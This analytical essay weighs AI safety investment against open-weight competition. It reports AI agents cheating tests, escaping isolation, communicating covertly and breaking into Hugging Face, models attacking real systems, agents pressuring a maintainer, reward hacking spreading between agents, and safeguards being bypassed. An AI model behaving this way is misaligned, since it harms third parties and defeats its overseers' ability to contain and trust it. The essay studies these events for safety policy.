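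These percentages are not estimates of hᵢ, because Gray Swan's scenarios tempt models to cheat and most ordinary tasks don't. Low scores may also not hold on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because they couldn't solve them honestly. It also found that simple changes to the agents' environment reduced cheating by 87.7 per cent without making the agents less successful. A business can therefore substantially reduce its own harm per use, whichever model it has chosen.

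Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on further benchmarks. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection suggests that this collaboration did not lead to favorable treatment.

### Misuse that ends at the first refusal

Some deliberate misuse behaves like an accident in the formula. For example, someone furious with a former partner might ask a model how to get into the partner's email, be refused, and calm down by the next morning without trying another model. Displacement is zero for such people, so the benefit of refusing them grows in proportion to use. The number of such people is unknown because those who give up leave no record elsewhere.

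A test by Arena, a company that ranks AI models, shows how much repeating a dangerous request raises the chance that a model will comply. Arena took 735 dangerous requests involving hacking, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times, in an environment cut off from the internet. On average, the models complied in about 15 per cent of single runs, but for 28.8 per cent of the requests they complied at least once in five tries. The results, which 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports in Chinese, differ greatly between models. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6 per cent of runs, while M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, complied in 44.2 per cent.

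So even open-weight models, with their original refusals in place, refuse most people who ask once. But in 29.5 per cent of cases, the model refused only after it had already taken some action. Arena has not yet tested closed models this way, so the results do not show whether closed models would refuse more often.

Inkling 2 Small's higher refusal rate gives almost no protection against someone who also tries M3.1 Flash, even once. If they try each model once and the two models' refusals are independent, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.964 × 0.558, or 46 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for M3.1 Flash alone.

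### Failures that many copies share

The formula gives the correct average harm even when failures are linked, but the same average can include a rare disaster. Suppose people use a model a million times a day and each use has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 100 occur every day, and companies can plan for them. If they all come from one flaw that affects either every copy or none on a given day, there are no failures on most days and a million on one day in 10,000, which still averages 100 a day.

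A million simultaneous failures may do far more than 10,000 times the damage of 100, because the people who would normally repair them are overwhelmed. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures. Splitting use equally between two models with separate, equally likely flaws then halves the expected damage, because mass failures are twice as frequent but each does a quarter of the damage. Under that assumption, the split reduces expected damage even if the second model is somewhat more likely to fail, so it is not always safest for everyone to use the safest model. Open-weight models can add some variety to the market, but less if they have picked up a closed model's flaws by training on its answers.

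Agents can also pass failures on to each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat they could see, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. Something similar happened in the July break-in at Hugging Face, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 joined the attack, by Redwood Research's count. Preventing one agent from cheating can therefore prevent several more cases. But if cheating also spreads between different developers' models, a careful developer's agents may behave worse around a careless developer's.

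At least in closed models, a single repair removes a shared flaw for everyone, as when OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update.

### When users move to cheaper models

The value of A's work depends on A keeping its users, and price gives many of them a reason to leave. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2 per cent in August 2026, the month in which open-weight models first processed most of the tokens there. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Nagle and Yue calculated that OpenRouter's users could save more than 70 per cent by switching to open models that outperform the closed ones they use.

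In the example, A's improvement cut the total from 2,400 to 1,500 harmful mistakes a day while D had 10 per cent of use. If D's share rises to 28 per cent, the total returns to 2,400, and A's improvement has only offset the shift. If D's share reaches 70 per cent, the total is 4,500. A's model is as safe as before, but halving its rate now prevents only 300 mistakes a day instead of 900.

Shifts in usage do not always move people from a safer model to a less safe one. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* traces much of July's change to personal assistants, where most of the share that Google lost went to DeepSeek. Whether this shift increased harm depends on the particular models. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than any of the open-weight models did.

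A developer can also drive users away if its model is too cautious and refuses too many harmless requests. The safety gain per use then has to be large enough to make up for the uses lost to a worse model. When D has 70 per cent of use, halving D's mistake rate would prevent 2,100 mistakes a day, seven times as many as halving A's. As with smallpox, A could then do more good by helping D directly than by further improving its own model.

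## Defensive discoveries and the head start they give

A developer can also protect people who use another developer's model, or no model at all. If its model finds a flaw in a common program and the maintainers fix it, everyone who installs the update is safer, even if a rival's model could not have found the flaw or the rival never looked. This kind of discovery is a best-shot good because the protection depends on the best finder.

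Developers can share a working test for dangerous abilities in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its work with defenders, the company supported the development of ExploitBench. CAISI later ran that benchmark on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's score on it. Anthropic's support therefore helped a government institute and a Chinese competitor measure models that Anthropic doesn't control. With even less effort, a developer that notices a new ability in its own model can warn governments and software companies to expect it in other developers' models.

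These goods are only approximately best-shot, since a weaker model may find flaws that the leader misses. The leader's contribution is also limited to its lead over the runner-up, which for a discovery is measured in time. If another defender would have found the same flaw a month later, the leader has given the world one extra month of protection against it.

A discovery also protects nobody until maintainers write a patch and users install it, and both need to happen before attackers can find and use the flaw. The head start is the period in which defenders can use an ability before it is available without safeguards. One developer can create a head start for everyone, but each defender has to use it separately.

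### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to use a head start began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic described it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits without human help. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it believed no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software.

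By May 22, Anthropic and the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic did not publish how many of the flaws the partners found had been fixed. It withheld most details because software companies usually wait about 90 days before describing a flaw publicly, so that users have time to update.

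The record is much clearer for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Its figures for May 22 show where the work piled up:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos Preview's own estimate of severity | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
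| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the 1,752 flaws reported by the model that people checked, 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. The delays came after the model found a flaw, because someone had to reproduce it, check that no fix existed, and write a report that maintainers would trust when they were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for the raw findings, so 175 of the 530 reports went out without a human check.

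Anthropic's public dashboard for the same day showed that, across all severities, 1,596 flaws had been reported to maintainers and 97 had been patched, according to Openwall (2026), a security project. Five months into the programme, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that 202 had been patched, or 0.8 per cent of the scans' findings. Another 2,096 had gone to maintainers without a confirmed fix, and about nine-tenths of the findings had not reached a maintainer.

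Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure in May. Most reports were still inside the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were overloaded. The first reason no longer applied when VulnCheck did its count, because the window for anything reported by May 22 had closed on August 20. Silent fixes may still account for some of the shortfall, but they don't explain why most findings had never reached a maintainer.

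The security expert Bruce Schneier was scathing about the May results in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. A June 2026 review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, partly supports this last claim. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

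In May, Anthropic offered business customers a tool that scans their code with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was already on general sale. Anthropic reports that customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks, about ten times as many as the open-source scans led to in five months. The flaws may differ in severity, but Anthropic's explanation for the gap is convincing. The businesses were fixing their own code and did not have to persuade a stranger to do it. For open-source projects, more of the maintainers' time would probably have protected more software than a better model would.

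### Whether GLM-5.3 ended the head start

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks, and Axios reports that only selected security partners had access during that time. In late August, Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. In its description of the released model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". This is a little odd, since Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on security tasks, but it suggests that even the developer had less warning than it wanted.

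If GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, defenders had a head start of four to five months. Three organisations have published findings relevant to this comparison.

According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI's September 17 assessment found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That ranking does not establish that GLM-5.3 had caught up with a restricted closed model.

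Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, went further on September 29, writing that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, a post on a Spanish-language company blog, gives the numbers behind the comparison. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques that failed against Claude to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

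Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, and a dangerous rival with weak safeguards makes Anthropic's own restrictions look wise. But other evidence supports the comparison. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported a score for GLM-5.3 only about three points below the one CAISI reported for Mythos Preview. Z.ai also gains from a high score, but it has no reason to help Anthropic make a case against it.

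The Epoch AI hacking index that Barry used gives a slightly less alarming result. GLM-5.3 scored just below GPT-5.5, which scored a little below Mythos Preview.

The findings conflict mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's index combines many kinds of hacking test into one number, whereas Anthropic's comparison covers only the skill of building a working exploit, and a model can match another at that skill while still being behind on average. GLM-5.3 had improved most at building exploits. Z.ai claimed that it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks, and Japan's AI safety institute reached a similar result in an evaluation it published on October 30, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

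GLM-5.3 was weaker at running long attacks, which is a separate skill. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

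The exploit results matter most to a defender with unpatched software, because a person can do the remaining steps of an attack by hand. By that measure, the head start was over, or nearly over, by the end of August. Anyone who thinks GLM-5.3 fell short could say the head start lasted at least until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, six or seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming forecasts, but the weights had been available for less than six weeks, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

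### Fixes that reach attackers before users

A flaw can remain dangerous for a while after maintainers fix it. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before it sends the fix to users in the next update. Anyone who studies the new code during this interval, called the patch gap, can work out what was wrong with the old code. Attackers have long known this, but exploiting the gap took an expert a lot of time.

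*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test of whether an open-weight model could do this work in place of an expert. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and it produced working exploits for all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The exploits could have let an attacker steal files and saved passwords from a person who only visited a web page. Each one cost about $1,000 in computing, and the quickest took 12 hours. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any company hosting it refused.

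The $1,000 price excludes a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would also bear some of that cost, although a gang could spread it over many attacks. The researchers spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser without achieving a successful attack. They don't find that reassuring, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might change the result.

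Early access alone does not seem to be enough to protect Firefox users. Mozilla used its access to Mythos Preview about as well as anyone, repairing 271 flaws in one version. Those repairs were worth making, but new flaws keep appearing, and each published repair points to a weakness in the version that people are still running. The more flaws a project like Glasswing finds, the more of these repairs maintainers publish. If updates follow slowly, defenders lose part of their head start to attackers.

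Some of that waste is avoidable. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but the model needed no more than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend that maintainers keep fixes private until release and get them to users faster. The successful attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on October 27. Keeping source code secret would help less than it sounds, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from the finished program in Windows, whose code is not public.

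### How quickly the exposed share falls

A simple model shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose that every system is exposed when a developer first shares a discovery with defenders, and that the exposed share halves every T months as people repair their systems. If an open-weight model catches up after L months, the share still exposed at that point is

E = (1/2)^(L/T)

The estimates of the lag in hacking suggest trying four months and seven.

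| Time for the exposed share to halve | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after a 7-month lag | Reduction from the extra 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% | 0.4 points |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 16 points |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 24 months | 89% | 82% | 7 points |

Three extra months help most when repair takes about as long as the lag between frontier and open-weight models, because fast defenders have already finished when the lag ends and slow ones have barely begun.

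In this model, repairing systems twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the lag. With a four-month lag, cutting the halving time from two months to one lowers the exposed share from 25 to 6 per cent, as would extending the lag to eight months. Developers of closed models have limited influence over how soon others catch up, but software companies and their customers have much more influence over how soon they install updates.

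Any delay before repairs begin shortens the head start by the same amount. If people need three months to check the findings and write the reports, a four-month lag leaves only one month for repair. With a halving time of two months, 71 per cent of systems are still exposed when the lag ends, compared with 25 per cent if repairs had begun at once. The Glasswing scans met this kind of delay, as most findings were still waiting for somebody to pass them on.

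The dashboard figures give a rough estimate of T for open-source maintainers. On May 22, 1,499 of the reported flaws had no patch. When VulnCheck counted more than three months later, the total number of patches had risen by 105. Even if all 105 were for flaws on the May list, about 93 per cent of that list was still open, which implies a halving time of more than two years. The true time is probably shorter, because of the silent fixes and because maintainers may sensibly leave trivial flaws until last, but it would have to be far shorter to reach two months.

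Fixes spread quickly in programs like Firefox, where one company controls the code and most copies update themselves. They spread slowly to medical devices, factory controllers and old servers that operators are afraid to restart. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

The model overstates how much defenders gain from repairs, because it counts exposed systems without accounting for attackers searching for them. If 9 per cent of a million companies are still exposed, a gang that scans the whole internet can find 90,000 possible victims, more than it could attack. Repairs then protect the companies that made them but do little to reduce the gang's income. The full benefit comes only when targets become scarce or the remaining ones are not worth attacking.

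### Cryptography and biology

A discovery announced on December 5, 2026 will take far longer to act on. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two closed developers reported that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is real and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record.

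A head start is more useful here because the replacement already exists, but switching to it is slow. Encryption is built into bank cards, cars, satellites and countless programs, and both ends of a connection have to change. In a 2024 draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the US standards institute NIST planned to retire the older methods by 2035. If the exposed share halved every 24 months, about 2 per cent would remain after eleven years, so the bottom row of the table reasonably approximates a migration on that schedule.

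If open-weight models caught up after a lag of four to seven months, 82 to 89 per cent of systems would still be exposed. The lag may be longer than usual because the discovery came from unreleased models, but even a full year would leave 71 per cent exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Even two of the best-informed companies may therefore need most of a typical lag to protect themselves.

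Secrecy will help for a time, but probably not for long after other developers reach the same ability, since two companies have already found weaknesses independently. Everyone else also knows from the announcement that there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Some of the damage may also be impossible to repair, because a spy agency that has stored encrypted messages can read them once it learns how, if the weaknesses turn out to affect the method that protected them.

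Biological defences are slow for more physical reasons. A developer whose tests show that a model could help someone make a pathogen can warn every government within a day. The governments then need stockpiles of masks, cleaner air in public buildings, factories that can produce a new vaccine, and laws that make DNA companies screen their orders. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. But the first results from large trials did not come until November, and even rich countries took until well into 2021 to vaccinate most adults.

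In fields like these, a few more months of lag change little, so either warnings must come much earlier or the lag must be far longer. Developers can get earlier warnings by testing for signs that a model is approaching a dangerous ability instead of waiting until it has one. Removing dangerous biology from the training data of open-weight models might make the lag far longer, if the method works on large models. If the exposed share halves every 24 months, a two-year delay would cut it to a half and a six-year delay to an eighth.

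### What delay can buy

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, makes the most direct argument for the value of extra time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that trying to keep a dangerous ability out of other hands permanently would either fail or require very intrusive control over computing, because the cost of reproducing what a leading model can do falls too quickly. Society instead gets an "adaptation buffer", a period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Toner wants governments to use that period deliberately, treating the leading models as a preview of what everyone will soon have.

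In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why such a period exists. Better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a model of any given ability. More developers can then afford an ability that only the leaders used to have, which the paper calls the access effect. The leaders also get a better model for the same spending, which the paper calls the performance effect.

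Suppose a dangerous ability takes $100 million of training today and that the cost halves every year. A developer with $12.5 million can reach it in three years. By then, the leader's $100 million will buy a model that would cost $800 million today. Falling costs therefore bring dangerous abilities to followers, while the richest developers still reach each new ability first. This repeatedly gives the leaders a chance to warn others and build defences, but it also means the public depends on them to report what they find.

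In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and their co-authors discuss what people should do with the time a head start gives them. They expect restrictions on models to become less feasible as more developers reach a given ability. They divide the alternatives into avoiding harmful use, for example through criminal penalties for hackers; defending against it, for example with software patches; and remedying the damage, for example with backups that let a hospital restore its records.

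This usefully corrects the exposure model, which counts only repairs to known flaws. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack through a flaw that no model had found. In May, Anthropic similarly advised network operators to require a second proof of identity at login and keep thorough logs, which both improve security even when a particular patch arrives late.

None of this work shows that people will use the time. A hospital board may not spend money on a danger that only 50 organisations can see, and restricting a model can create false comfort. The evidence from Glasswing is mixed. Anthropic reports that the project led many other organisations to examine their code with models already on sale, and that some large companies are releasing far more patches than before. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, put more than five times the usual number into one release. Nobody knows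 how much of this a public release would have prompted anyway, perhaps faster and with more damage.

Lawfare is harsher on restrictions, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "unwinnable". It wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about the security of their own systems. Toner would agree that things are heading that way. But Lawfare also expects the security work to be a "heavy lift", and restrictions that delay bad actors give governments more time to do it. The objection is strongest against governments that restrict models and do nothing else.

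### Defenders without access

A developer that restricts a model to trusted defenders also decides who counts as one. Glasswing's partners were mostly large organisations. Small software firms, town councils and volunteer maintainers in poor countries had no access to Mythos Preview, though attackers may well target them first. Open weights would have been available to all of them. When Hugging Face was broken into, its investigators relied on GLM-5.2 because commercial models refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions more. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

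Anthropic responds that the partners' work protects others. When Cloudflare or Mozilla repairs its software, every customer benefits, including those outside Glasswing. But these repairs don't fix badly configured networks or flaws in programs that companies wrote for themselves, and small organisations have plenty of both.

Suppose, in the exposure model, that 60 per cent of systems run on the partners' software and the number of these still exposed halves every two months, while the other 40 per cent stay exposed until an open-weight model appears. After a four-month lag, 55 per cent of all systems are still exposed. Three more months of lag would lower that to 45 per cent. Extending access so that the partners' repairs cover 80 per cent of systems would lower it to 40 per cent with the lag still at four months.

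Widening access adds risk, because every new partner is another place where an account could leak or an employee could misuse the model. Anthropic has tried several compromises. It planned to work with the US and allied governments on adding more partners, and offered its scanning tools to qualifying customers. It also lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. In June 2026 it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that pass some risky requests to a weaker model. These measures help firms that have a security team and the time to apply. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library at weekends is more likely to need someone else to write and test the patch and send it ready to install.

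## Loss of control: whether a safe leading model protects against unsafe followers

Frontier developers can also lose control of their own models, and a rival's open-weight model does nothing to prevent this. A developer trains, tests, and often uses a new model internally before anyone outside can use it, so the dangers of a new level of ability usually appear at the developer first.

Even if the leading model behaves safely, less safe models will reach the same ability some months later. Whether the leading model can protect people from them is a separate, harder question.

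### Leading models that attacked real systems

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it never meant to release. In July it was testing the hacking ability of one of them, which was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and had fewer safeguards than the models its customers use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of the model that should have been working separately and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

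The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the marking software would check their method. The break-in therefore gained them nothing. Some agents dropped their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. This is more worrying than cheating because access is useful for almost any goal. Others recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

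OpenAI ran its internal tests without some of the protections its customers get. When it later tested for the same behaviour with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also believes its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. It reached that conclusion knowing what to look for, so the monitoring might do worse against a new kind of misbehaviour.

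OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and carried on. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

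Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. But its later investigation found that its models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and would take harmful actions to complete a task.

AISI saw similar behaviour when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It found that in ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic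 models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers did not yet know whether the agents understood that their actions were real. When AISI replayed the scenario later in the year and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

The reported harm from these incidents was limited, and the models lacked some of the safeguards they have in normal use. But testers have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so frontier developers will keep running their most capable models without some of them. Only the developer and its testing partners can contain a model during these tests.

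### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen what it considered high levels of deception.

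The decision protected everyone who would have used GPT-6.1 Astra, which a rival's open-weight model would not have done. It did less to protect OpenAI, which still had the model. When OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it explained that it had recently introduced an alignment evaluation that can stop its own staff from using a new model. That evaluation addresses the kind of danger that appeared in July, when no customer was involved.

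Outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to passing, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision if a competitor had been further ahead. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that the delay didn't stop OpenAI from producing a better-behaved model soon afterwards.

### Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that a safe leader would go a long way towards protecting people from unsafe followers. He doesn't believe the leading companies have such a model, since in his view nobody yet knows how to align AI. But if they did, he thinks that the threat of a takeover by open-weight AI would be limited, for three reasons:

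1. The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight models and will probably stay ahead.
2. Safe closed models could use those six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response.
3. Even after open-weight models catch up, the offence-defence balance will favour the defenders.

If Alexander is right, unsafe open-weight models make frontier safety work more valuable, because a safe leading model would protect even people who never use it. If the leading model is unsafe, the argument gives no reason to expect that protection, and the followers may not be the main problem.

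### How much of the lead remains

Six months is a fair summary of the measured lags, though it slightly overstates the lag in hacking, which AISI found to be four to seven months. According to AsiaOne, NIST, which houses CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

A cautious leader also loses some of its lead. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI says it did not restart one large training run until August 28, which was 38 days after it disclosed the incident. That is about a fifth of a six-month lead, although the delay affected only part of the company's work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some training too. Followers that learn from the leaders' methods and outputs may also slow down when the leaders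 do, so a pause may shorten the lead by less than the length of the pause.

The lead could change much faster if AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI. If a leader's research then ran ten times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as five years did at the old pace, and followers without that help would fall far behind. But the lead could also vanish if someone stole the improved model, if a follower found a method that needs little computing power, or if a careful leader slowed down while a careless follower carried on. OpenAI reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the possibility of such self-improvement calls for "extreme caution", but a company that followed this advice would hold back when its lead could grow fastest.

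Alexander is less worried about open weights than he was in 2016, because today's users can run a model but cannot improve on it. This is broadly true of users without large computing budgets, although skilled users can already fine-tune a model for particular tasks. It will be less true if an open-weight model becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself on rented machines.

### Whether a warning would come in time

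The Hugging Face incident gives little reason to rely on early warning. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents using the message board and the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed a shared system, which staff repaired without understanding what had caused the crash. OpenAI detected the wider activity on July 19, almost eight weeks after the first sign and six days after the main break-in at Hugging Face. It told the public two days later, so nearly all the delay was inside the company.

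That was a failure to notice an unsafe model. Alexander imagines a safe model that helps its developer look for danger. OpenAI now uses automated monitors that page staff when an agent misbehaves. For the worst alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company with working monitors like these could warn others much sooner.

People would then have to act on the warning. Alexander is pessimistic about this, and writes in the same essay that the public "hates preparing for impending threats, but loves reacting" to them afterwards. He thinks reacting will be good enough for hacking and terrorism, because a small disaster would come before a large one and governments would respond to it. But he acknowledges that terrorist attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small disaster happens in time.

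He treats an AI takeover differently, because a capable hostile system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He therefore thinks people should prepare in advance, although he also says they are bad at this. The safe leader could do some of the preparation without waiting for politicians, such as finding software flaws. People would still have to get those flaws fixed, as with Project Glasswing.

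The agents of 2026 did not hide well, which is some reason for hope. They crashed a server and left a record of their reasoning. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable ability soon. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind in hacking, counted from July, one could match the agents' ability between November 2026 and February 2027.

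### A follower under examination

Open weights have one advantage for anyone trying to contain a dangerous model, because outsiders can examine it, which they can't do with a secret model in a government laboratory. Several organisations tested GLM-5.3 within weeks of its release, and the security firm Irregular published its results in October.

GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks, but it was well behind GPT-6 Astra in the kind of long, coordinated operation that an AI system would need to evade human control.

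The model was also unreliable at following instructions. In one set of tests, Irregular told it not to reproduce computer code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answers. Pogorelec reports that in a separate test of finding flaws, which did not forbid this, remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular advises companies to check how reliably the model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom to act.

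Breaking a rule to get a correct answer is much milder than breaking into another company, but in both cases a model ignored a limit to succeed at a task. OpenAI's agents did far more damage because they were more capable and could work together. According to AsiaOne, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operators' control. This lack of evidence may be because the models are weaker, fewer people have looked, or their developers publish less about what goes wrong.

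If a future open-weight model combines GLM-5.3's disregard for instructions with the ability of OpenAI's July model, thousands of operators will each have to contain their own copy, some with good monitoring and others with none.

### When more spending helps the defender

The offence-defence balance, r, is the number of dollars an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar spent on defence. An attacker needs $2 billion to overcome a $1 billion defence if r is 2, but only $100 million if r is 0.1.

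Alexander expects the balance to favour the defenders but gives no evidence. "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that when both sides invest more, the extra investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a small army cannot guard a whole border, so an equally small invading army can march through a gap. When both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

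They expect a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has not fixed. If the defender fixes everything it finds, that number is

1,000 × p(1 − p)

It rises until each side finds half the flaws and then falls, but the fall depends on the defender fixing the flaws it finds. The last column of the table shows the case where the defender fixes only a tenth of them.

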